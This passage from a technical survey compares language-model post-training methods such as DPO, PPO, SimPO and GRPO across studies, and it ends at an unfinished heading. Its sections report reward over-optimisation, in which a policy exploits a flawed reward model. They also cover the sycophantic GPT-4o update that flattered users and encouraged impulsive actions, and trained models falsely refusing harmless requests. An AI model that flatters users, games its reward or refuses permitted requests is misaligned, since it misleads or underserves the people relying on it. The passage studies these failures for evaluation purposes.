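For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) built OXRL, a shared code base for 51 training methods, and used it for about 240 training runs. The main comparison covers eight methods on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes. Five of the methods are supervised fine-tuning, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. The other three, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those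 with above-average rewards.

Li trained the models on problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and tested them on 1,319 other problems from it. The scores are percentages of correct final answers. A dash means Li did not run that combination.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
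| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

SGRPO was the best method at 1.5B, nearly 9 points ahead of DPO. Of the five methods Li ran at both 1.5B and 7B, SimPO moved from last to first and supervised fine-tuning from first to last. Li concludes that results from small models do not predict which method will be best for larger ones.

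In a second experiment, Li trained 20 versions of the DPO loss, including DPO itself, on the 1.5B model with five random seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, followed by DPOP, which weights the pairs differently, at 53.6%. Neither was significantly better than DPO after correction for 19 comparisons. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li estimates from these experiments that model size accounts for about 50 points, the choice between reinforcement learning and fixed answers for about 9, and the choice of loss for about 1.

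### How far the OXRL results hold

These scores measure accuracy in school mathematics, so they can't establish which method produces answers people prefer. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the five methods Li tested at 1.5B parameters differed by only half a point. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning changes the data as well as the loss, because supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions while the preference methods used pairs of the model's own answers.

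**Answer format** affects how the methods rank. The main scores count an answer only if the model writes it in the required form. Li also reports scores under a looser rule that also accepts answers found elsewhere in the text. At 7B, DPO comes first under the looser rule with 85.0% and SimPO comes fourth of five with 81.0%, so SimPO's rise to first place depends on the strict rule. Supervised fine-tuning falls from first to last under both rules, though it trails SimPO by less than a point under the looser one.

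The distortion is worse at 3B. The starting model scores 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one. In the original run, supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score to 18.0% but lowered the looser score by nearly 19 points, to 44.3%, so anyone reading only the strict scores would mistake this loss for an improvement.

**Random seeds** are another weakness. After the original runs, Li discovered that the software had ignored the seed when ordering the training examples, so repeated runs of the methods without reinforcement learning were usually exact copies. Li corrected this and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. Their ranking stayed the same, but DPO fell from 51.2% to 49.1% and SimPO from 43.4% to 38.7%. At 3B, DPO has two corrected runs, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%, and the other methods have one each. The 7B models have no corrected runs, so each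 method effectively has one run at that size. SimPO's strict lead over DPO at 7B is 2.0 points, which is less than the 2.7-point margin of error from the choice of problems alone if the scores are treated as unpaired.

**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains small added matrices instead. Li used it for all the 7B runs, but trained all the weights of the smaller models in the main comparison. Li repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA to separate its effect from that of model size, and the scores were almost the same. This is only weak evidence that LoRA made little difference at 7B, because the strict scores used depend mostly on formatting and there are no 7B runs without LoRA. Li also kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶ throughout. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training, which may be why supervised fine-tuning gained only 0.6 points at 7B.

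Li attributes DPO's 68-point rise between the 3B and 7B LoRA runs to model size. The starting models already differ by 65 points, so most of that rise does not come from alignment.

Li used unusual **SimPO settings**, with β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5, which makes γ/β equal to 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the recommended ratio as 0.5, citing Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO. The ratio sets how far the preferred answer's average log probability must exceed the rejected answer's to meet the margin. At 0.5, the preferred answer's typical token must be about 1.6 times as probable as the rejected answer's. At 5, it must be about 148 times as probable, which hardly any pair will reach.

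Li's β of 0.1 for SimPO is also well below the values found by tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best β for SimPO was between 0.5 and 2 on their Llama and Mistral models, and 20 on Qwen 2.5 7B in mathematics. With Li's settings, the loss gives a weight of 0.62 to a pair whose answers the policy scores equally, and 0.60 to a pair in which the preferred answer leads by 1 in average log probability. With the settings tuned for Qwen, these weights are about 1 and 0.02, so training concentrates on the pairs that need correction. Li describes the settings of the 20 DPO variants as published defaults, but SimPO's settings don't fit that description. SimPO's last place at 1.5B may therefore reflect the settings more than the method.

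Tuned SimPO also trailed in mathematics. On GSM8K with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured 78.9% for SimPO, the lowest of their eight methods, and 83.0% for DPO. They used a base model, different training problems and random sampling, so their scores are not directly comparable with Li's. However, DPO led SimPO by about 4 points both in their results and under Li's looser scoring.

Statistical power limits what the 20 variants can establish. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a 1-point difference with 80% power. But DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, and a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has an uncorrected 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points, which is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 1 point for the effect of the loss. ORPO's loss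 also contains a fine-tuning term, and supervised fine-tuning alone beat DPO at this size. In 12 of the variants, all five seeds had identical final training losses, so the seeds may not be independent repetitions. The experiment is good evidence against large gains from a new loss at default settings, but it doesn't rule out gains of several points.

### Other controlled comparisons

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) are earlier studies from the debate over PPO and DPO whose designs still matter. The five studies differ most in how they measured success and where DPO's training answers came from.

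| Study | Methods | Models | DPO's training answers | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 8, and 20 versions of DPO | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 7B | collected earlier from the model itself | accuracy in mathematics |
| Spangher and colleagues | 17 | Gemma, 2B | new answers during training | win rate against the starting model |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 8 without a reward model | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 3B to 14B | fixed data sets | win rates and accuracy in mathematics |
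| Xu and colleagues | mainly PPO and DPO | up to 34B | fixed data sets, and an iterative version | dialogue and programming tests |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO and DPO | Tülu 2, 13B | fixed data sets | average over 11 benchmarks |

### Differences between loss functions

Gorbatovski and colleagues found that many reported advantages over DPO disappeared once every method had a fine-tuned starting model and a tuned β. In summarisation, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and the eighth, ASFT, won 87.2%. The methods also differed little on the general tests with a 3B model.

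Llama 3.1 8B won more comparisons on Arena-Hard when trained with pairwise methods, whose losses depend on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, than with pointwise methods, which raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's separately. The pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons, and the pointwise methods (ASFT, NCA and two others) won 13.5% to 17.3%. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, this one gave the largest difference, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. In mathematics, the difference was absent at 7B and small at 14B, where the pairwise methods averaged 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise ones 30.8% to 31.0%.

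Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pointwise loss keeps changing scores after the policy has learned which answer is better. If the warm answer already scores well above the blunt one, raising both scores by the same amount changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Under a pointwise loss, the policy may therefore use some of its limited capacity on shifts that don't affect the ranking. This would matter little on easy tasks, where the policy has capacity to spare, or on very hard ones, where it has too little under either loss. They support the idea with a simulation using tiny neural networks and an analysis of real data, but still present it as a hypothesis.

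Li's results are compatible with this but don't confirm it. At 1.5B, Cal-DPO, a pointwise method, scored 52.2% against DPO's 49.8%, a difference that chance could explain. In both studies, no pairwise loss reliably beat DPO. Their results differ on SimPO. It had the highest Arena-Hard win rate on Llama 3.1 8B when tuned, but the lowest score of Li's 20 variants when run with β = 0.1.

### Different names for the same loss

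Some of the methods in these comparisons are closer than their names suggest. ASFT's preference loss uses an answer's log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its per-token probability. The sigmoid of the log odds is p itself, so the loss simplifies to:

ASFT preference loss = −log p(A) − log(1 − p(B))

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for training a yes-or-no classifier, with A labelled "yes" and B labelled "no". The first term is also the usual fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, so adding a separate fine-tuning term, as the original ASFT does, only gives that first term more weight.

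ORPO's preference loss differs from ASFT's by one term:

ORPO preference loss = ASFT preference loss + log[ p(A)(1 − p(B)) + p(B)(1 − p(A)) ]

If p(A) is 0.6 and p(B) is 0.3, the ASFT loss is 0.87, and adding the extra term of −0.62 gives the ORPO loss of 0.25. The extra term makes ORPO pairwise, because the loss then depends only on the difference between the two answers' log odds. With only this difference in the loss, ORPO scored 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and ASFT scored 16.4% when Gorbatovski and colleagues ran both methods from the same fine-tuned model, before tuning β.

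DPO, ORPO and SimPO without its margin share one form, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), and differ only in how they calculate the score r. General preference optimisation (GPO) includes DPO and IPO as special cases. Spangher and colleagues report win rates of 49% for GPO and 69% for DPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness task. Because GPO can reproduce DPO, the gap must come from the version and settings they used, or from chance. A researcher proposing a new loss should first check whether it reduces to an existing one under some settings.

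### Fixed answers and new answers

Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments. They also give an extreme example of DPO favouring an answer that is absent from its data. Suppose the starting model gives the warm answer and the blunt answer 50% of the time each, and never gives a list of statistics. The data contain one pair, in which the warm answer is preferred. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the policy stops giving the blunt answer, so a policy that gives the warm answer 10% of the time and the statistics 90% of the time is optimal under DPO. PPO's KL penalty rules that policy out because the starting model gives the statistics zero probability.

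Xu and colleagues found that PPO needed careful tuning to do well. It depended on large batches, on normalising its estimates of how much better than expected each answer was, and on slowly updating the model used for the KL penalty. Their best-known result, 22.4% on a set of competitive programming problems, improved on the 16.4% of AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, so it does not measure PPO's advantage over DPO.

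Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO more directly by training the same 13B model with each method on five data sets, using the same examples for DPO as for PPO's reward model. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. On average, it scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

Spangher and colleagues instead found that DPO did better than PPO. With a 7B model as judge, DPO won 69% of comparisons with the starting model on both summarisation and the helpfulness and harmlessness task, while PPO won 58% and 59%. Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so it shared what may be PPO's main advantage. They tuned PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature, but not the factors that Xu and colleagues had found important. The model they trained had only 2 billion parameters, which may also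 have affected the result.

Their finer rankings are less certain. GRPO had the highest win rate in summarisation, at 75%, but with 200 prompts each method's margin of error is about 6 points. IPO won 69% of comparisons in summarisation and 51% on the other task. Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is 70% accurate. If it had been right 70% of the time whichever answer was better, no method could have had an observed win rate above 70%, so the judge either was more accurate on these comparisons or favoured the trained models.

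Li's result for SGRPO fits the view that new answers help. SGRPO scored slightly below DPO at 0.5B and well above it at 1.5B, which Li attributes to the larger model producing enough correct solutions to learn from. However, SGRPO ran without a KL penalty, so the policy may also have moved further from its starting model. Li compares only final scores, which don't show how far it moved.

### The effect of the data

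Ivison and colleagues also kept the training method fixed and changed the data. They trained the same model with DPO on 14 preference data sets and averaged each resulting model's scores over the same benchmarks.

| Training data for DPO | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 56.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| HelpSteer | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 |
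| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged scores for separate qualities | 60,908 | 61.0 |

The best and worst data sets are 9.5 points apart. Much of the low score for Chatbot Arena comes from the safety tests, but the range is still 4.8 points without the two Arena data sets. A range over many options will naturally exceed an average difference between two, so the fairest comparison uses the five data sets on which Ivison and colleagues ran both methods. On those five, changing the data moved DPO's score by up to 6.3 points, while switching from DPO to PPO changed the score by at most 1.2.

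More data did not always give better results. Training on HelpSteer worked about as well as training on HH-RLHF, with a seventeenth of the data. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both include a separate rating for each quality of a response. Averaging UltraFeedback's separate ratings, instead of using its single overall score, raised the result by 0.7 points, the same as the average gain from replacing DPO with PPO.

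The data used before preference training also matter, although a small amount may be enough. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of about 208,000 conversations, then applied each of their eight methods. With about 10% of the conversations, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores on AlpacaEval 2. At 3%, the methods ranked differently, with DPO and IPO ahead of ORPO and SimPO.

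## Checking for losses that a win rate hides

A win rate combines everything a judge likes about an answer into one number, so it can rise while something that users need gets worse. Training makes this more likely, because a policy can learn to produce answers that its reward model scores too highly. For example, a reward model trained on choices like Anna's may give high scores to answers that are even warmer than A but contain no advice. The reward then keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

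### Proxy rewards and gold rewards

Measuring over-optimisation with people would require a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in their place. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, as the true quality of an answer. They used its scores to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both models. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

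best-of-N sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is not the one in the training objective. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold reward would be 0.90 at N = 16, peak at 1.00 near N = 148, and fall to 0.66 at N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

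Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. The observed fall therefore implies another kind of error, such as the proxy overrating answers unlike those in its training data.

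More data and larger proxies gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, and repeating the same data four times didn't help. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N sampling did for the same improvement. Curves of quality against KL divergence are therefore a poor way to compare such different methods.

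### Later experiments

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a similar method called SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Policies with a weak KL limit often did best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO and the larger models were less prone to over-optimisation.

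Penalising length during training did not prevent the decline. The share of preference pairs that a policy ranked correctly had almost no relation to its win rate, so that measure would not have revealed the decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the experiment doesn't settle the curve's exact shape.

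Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. They derived a ceiling on the average gain in gold reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, the two terms are equal at a KL divergence of 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 7.6 with 100,000. Ten times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about 20%, even if the developer also loosens the KL limit.

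In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, a curve of this general form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. This supports relaxing the KL limit slowly as the data grow, but developers can't use the curve to calculate a specific limit because they can't observe p. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and a direct reweighting of the starting model's probabilities, but not PPO or DPO.

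A large rise in win rate need not damage other abilities. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues trained a model at Amazon in eight stages, ending with reinforcement learning against a reward model. This last stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0 from 83.1% to 89.1% for hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% for creative writing. The three benchmarks they report monitoring, which cover mathematics and instruction following, changed by at most 1.3 points.

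Other prompts had worked less well. Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF made the model worse at coding and instruction following, and prompts from HelpSteer3 made it worse at scientific reasoning. The short list of monitored benchmarks may also have missed a loss. The score on Seal-0, a test of web search, fell from 54.0% before the last stage to 51.4% after it.

### Five qualities measured separately

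In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2026), Janiak, Moska and colleagues compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on five qualities. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, then trained a copy with each method on general requests and safety data. Llama 3.1 70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. One of the five qualities is proactivity, which means that a model refusing a harmful request also explains the danger or suggests a safe alternative. Another is diversity, and its score averages three measures of how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

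In the table, the first number in each cell comes from test prompts in the same data sets as the training prompts. The second comes from other data sets: BeaverTails for unsafe answers and proactivity, and AlpacaEval for the rest. All figures except diversity are percentages, and higher is better for every measure except unsafe answers.

| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Unsafe answers | Proactivity | Diversity |
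|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.0 / 60.5 | 61.2 / 48.7 | 19.5 / 58.1 | 53.9 / 9.9 | 0.47 / 0.54 |
| PPO | 77.6 / 58.9 | 62.1 / 56.1 | 5.2 / 17.9 | 67.2 / 46.1 | 0.48 / 0.54 |
| DPO | 76.5 / 66.2 | 43.1 / 25.6 | 1.5 / 11.0 | 94.0 / 63.2 | 0.47 / 0.52 |
| ORPO | 77.6 / 62.1 | 61.9 / 44.1 | 8.5 / 41.6 | 72.8 / 22.7 | 0.49 / 0.56 |
| KTO | 79.7 / 66.9 | 40.1 / 31.9 | 4.0 / 28.6 | 86.3 / 36.8 | 0.46 / 0.50 |

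DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers to AlpacaEval prompts, but both were much less concise than the starting model. DPO's 7-point lead over PPO in factuality is larger than its margin of error, while PPO's 1.6-point loss against the starting model could be due to chance.

Safety on familiar prompts was a poor guide to safety on other prompts. ORPO gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the familiar harmful requests, 41.6% of those in BeaverTails and 45.8% of those in DataAdvisor, where the rates for PPO and DPO were about 2%. PPO also wrongly refused 5.2% of harmless AlpacaEval requests, compared with 0.9% to 2.2% for the other three methods. Janiak and colleagues had already kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that level.

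The safety ranking did not hold for a second model, Qwen2, which was trained without PPO. On BeaverTails, Qwen2 gave unsafe answers 42.4% of the time with DPO and 16.9% with KTO, whereas DPO was the safer of the two on LLaMA. The experiment therefore shows that methods can differ greatly in safety, but not that DPO is generally safer than KTO.

To check the judge, three expert annotators compared model answers with reference answers on 160 prompts, making 1,920 comparisons. They agreed with the judge on 98.4% of verdicts about unsafe answers, 84.8% about proactivity, 77.6% about factuality and 63.2% about conciseness. However, these model answers came from four newer models, including the judge itself, not the models in the table. The high agreement on safety may partly reflect how rarely those newer models answered harmful requests. On answers from Qwen2 trained with DPO, GPT-4o and the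 Llama judge agreed on 84.1% of factuality verdicts but only 53.3% of conciseness verdicts.

The judge assessed all the qualities in a single prompt, so its opinion of one could influence its verdict on another. The prompt always placed the policy's answer after the reference answer, which could introduce position bias, and counting ties as successes does not remove that bias. One of the prompt's four worked examples appears to have its labels reversed. It compares a bare refusal to explain shoplifting with a refusal that adds a warning and offers advice on protecting a shop, and it labels the longer answer more concise and less proactive.

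The judge model had also drafted the reference answers for BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, which people then corrected. Part of the drop in proactivity on those data sets may therefore come from more demanding references. The prompt and references were the same for every method, so the differences between methods are more reliable than the scores, except where the judge's errors depend on a feature of the answers, such as length.

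### Requests unlike the training data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of request and tested them on another. They define the generalisation gap as the win rate in the training domain minus the win rate in the test domain. In the widest shift, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person.

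| Method, trained on Reddit data only | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

DPO's win rate is much higher on Reddit posts than on news. But a smaller gap between the two win rates doesn't mean a method is better on news, because DPO, GRPO and PPO had almost the same win rate there. PPO's gap is negative because it did poorly on Reddit posts. Researchers should therefore report both win rates along with the gap.

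Karouzos and colleagues also tried pseudo-labelling. A larger teacher model wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers labelled each one as better than the human summary. Training on these pairs raised DPO's win rate on news to 78.5%. Some of that gain comes from the test's design, because the test counts wins over human summaries and the training had taught the model to prefer the teacher's summaries to human ones.

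To measure diversity, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, meaning and logical consistency. The meaning score was one minus the average cosine similarity between the summaries' embeddings. It was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO. With pseudo-labelling, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO, KTO and ORPO, but only to 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. Janiak and colleagues' combined diversity score changed little, but its meaning component fell from 0.29 to 0.20 for KTO on AlpacaEval, so each component is worth reporting.

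Summaries of unrelated articles also became more alike. About 10% of those from the pseudo-labelled model followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The teacher used the template at about the same rate. A judge that sees one article at a time can't detect this repetition.

The effect on safety depended on the model. When OLMo 3 7B had learned only to imitate the teacher's answers, a moderation filter passed 95.6% of its answers to requests about violence. Adding DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs lowered this to 63.1%, while the rate stayed above 95% with KTO and ORPO. A model that refused every request would score close to 100% on this test, so false refusals need a separate check.

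### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' choices can also hide a loss. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

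According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's offline tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it released the update.

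The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same problem arises when Anna prefers the warm answer tonight and regrets it after her presentation.

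OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. The account gives no test scores and doesn't separate the effects of the individual changes to the model, so it is weak evidence about the exact cause. It is much stronger evidence that a model can have a serious fault even when users approve of it and it scores well on existing tests.

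### A minimum set of checks

These checks compare the policy with its starting model, using the same prompts and settings. Researchers comparing two alignment methods should run them on both trained models. Personalised methods need these checks too, because adapting to a user can cause the same losses.

| Quality | One way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Ask short questions with known answers and have a program count the correct ones. |
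| Unsafe answers | Send harmful requests from a source absent from the training data, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts. |
| False refusals | Send harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count the refusals. |
| Diversity | Draw 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, calculate the average difference in meaning, and count openings that recur across prompts. |
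| Answer length | Record the median length and the length that only 5% of answers exceed. |
| General ability | Run tests of programming, mathematics and instruction following that a program can mark. |

A method may need an extra check, depending on its training signal. If it learns from users' ratings, for example, researchers can include a false opinion in each prompt and count how often the model agrees with it.

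Researchers should write down the largest acceptable loss for each quality before they see any results. The limit should depend on how much harm the loss would do in use. The limits for a homework helper might allow longer answers but almost no drop in accuracy, while a brainstorming tool needs a strict limit on lost diversity. A method passes this check, called a non-inferiority test, only if the whole 95% interval for the loss is within the limit.

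A small test can miss a large loss, so finding no significant loss is not enough. Suppose the largest acceptable loss in factual accuracy is 2 points. On 1,000 questions, the policy gets 55 wrong that the starting model got right, and 45 right that the starting model got wrong. The loss is 1 point, with a confidence interval from −1 to 3. This loss is not significant, but it could exceed the limit, so the method does not pass. If 5,000 questions gave the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.1 to 1.9 points, and the method would pass even though the loss is statistically significant.

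Detecting rare failures also requires large tests. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests, its true rate of unsafe answers to such requests could still be about 0.3%.

If a method must pass every check, no correction for multiple comparisons is needed, because each extra check makes it harder for a harmful method to pass. Extra checks also make it harder for a good method to pass. If a good method has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent checks, it has only a 53% chance of passing them all, so each test needs enough prompts to make a mistaken failure unlikely. If a method fails, its developers can tighten the KL limit or use a version saved earlier in training, then use new prompts to repeat all the checks and measure the win rate again.

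## Choosing data with known users

To test personalisation, an evaluator needs preference pairs labelled with the user who made each choice. The users must also disagree, because if everyone chooses the same answers, a general model will score as well as a personalised one. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to check a data set for such problems before using it to compare methods.

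### Four properties to check

Disagreement between users is the share of answer pairs on which they make different choices. Dong and colleagues count the pairs on which at least one user disagrees with the majority, and those on which at least 30% do. Both counts require several people to have judged the same two answers.

The answers must also differ in something that people disagree about. If both answers about the presentation were warm, Anna's and Ben's choices would not show how their tastes differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the values they preferred in answers varied far more than those expressed by 21 language models. When a model wrote four answers independently, an average of only 15% of the sets included one that favoured traditional values. Asking for four answers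 that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour particular values, using GPT-4o both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. With independent answers, the fine-tuned models' win rates stayed close to 50%, but with deliberately varied answers they reached about 70% to 90%.

Consistency within a user is how reliably someone sticks to their usual choice. Low consistency can look like disagreement between users. If five people have identical preferences but each mistakenly picks the answer they like less 10% of the time, at least one of them will do so on 41% of pairs. Without repeated choices from the same person, researchers can't separate mistakes from real differences. Dong and colleagues assume that people are at most about 90% consistent.

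Dong and colleagues calculate how often each user agrees with the majority vote and classify anyone below 50% as a minority user. In a small group, this can miss minority users because each user's own vote counts towards the majority. If five people vote at random, each agrees with the majority 69% of the time. Comparing each user only with the others avoids this problem.

The number of examples per user limits both what a method can learn and how precisely an evaluator can test it. If a model predicts 60% of a user's choices correctly on 15 test pairs, the margin of error is 25 percentage points. Results for single users are almost meaningless at that size, so the evaluator has to average over many users.

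### Room for improvement

Suppose that on every pair, 70% of users usually prefer one answer and 30% prefer the other, and that each user makes their own usual choice 90% of the time. A model that always follows the majority is right when a majority user chooses as usual or a minority user doesn't:

majority model = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%

A perfect personal model knows each user's usual choice and scores 90%, so personalisation can add at most 24 points. If m is the majority's share and c is the users' consistency, the room for improvement is:

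room = (1 − m) × (2c − 1)

| Majority's share | Consistency | Majority model | Perfect personal model | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 66% | 90% | 24 points |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 points |

An average of 66% can also hide poor accuracy for some users. If the same 30% of users are in the minority on every pair, the majority model scores 10% for those users and 90% for everyone else. If the minority changes from pair to pair, the model scores 66% for everyone. Evaluators therefore need to report accuracy per user, or at least per group of users, as well as the average.

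Researchers can estimate consistency (c), or how often a user makes their usual choice, by showing people some pairs twice. The two choices will match less often than c. When c is 90%, a user makes the usual choice both times on 81% of pairs and the unusual one both times on 1%, so the choices match on 82%.

The ceiling is also a useful check on the data. A model that predicts people's choices more reliably than they repeat them is probably relying on a cue unrelated to preference. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found such a cue in the published code for LoRe, a method that builds each user's reward from a few shared reward functions. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so brackets and quotation marks marked the rejected one. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted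 both answers the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

### Training users and new users

A personalised method learns from pairs supplied by training users, and the evaluator tests it on other pairs from the same users. New users supply no training pairs, so the method has to adapt to them from a few choices. The evaluator gives the method some of each new user's pairs as adaptation examples and withholds the rest as test examples.

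With 100 users and 60 pairs each, for example, an evaluator might use 80 users for training and keep 20 as new users. The method would be given 30 pairs from each new user and predict their choices on the other 30. Training users need test pairs too, because a method can work well for people with a long history and still adapt slowly to new users.

Real data sets allow only small versions of this split. For TL;DR, *PerSPL* (2026) uses 20 training users with 100 or 150 pairs each, and 20 new users with 50 adaptation pairs each. If the gain from personalisation varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over 20 new users has a margin of error above 4 points, however many pairs each person judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) splits a balanced part of PRISM, a larger data set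 of real choices, into 623 training users and 623 new users.

The evaluator has to separate prompts as well as people. If answers to one prompt appear in both training and test pairs, a model can memorise which answer people tend to prefer. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by holding out whole conversation turns with all their answers.

### Six data sets compared

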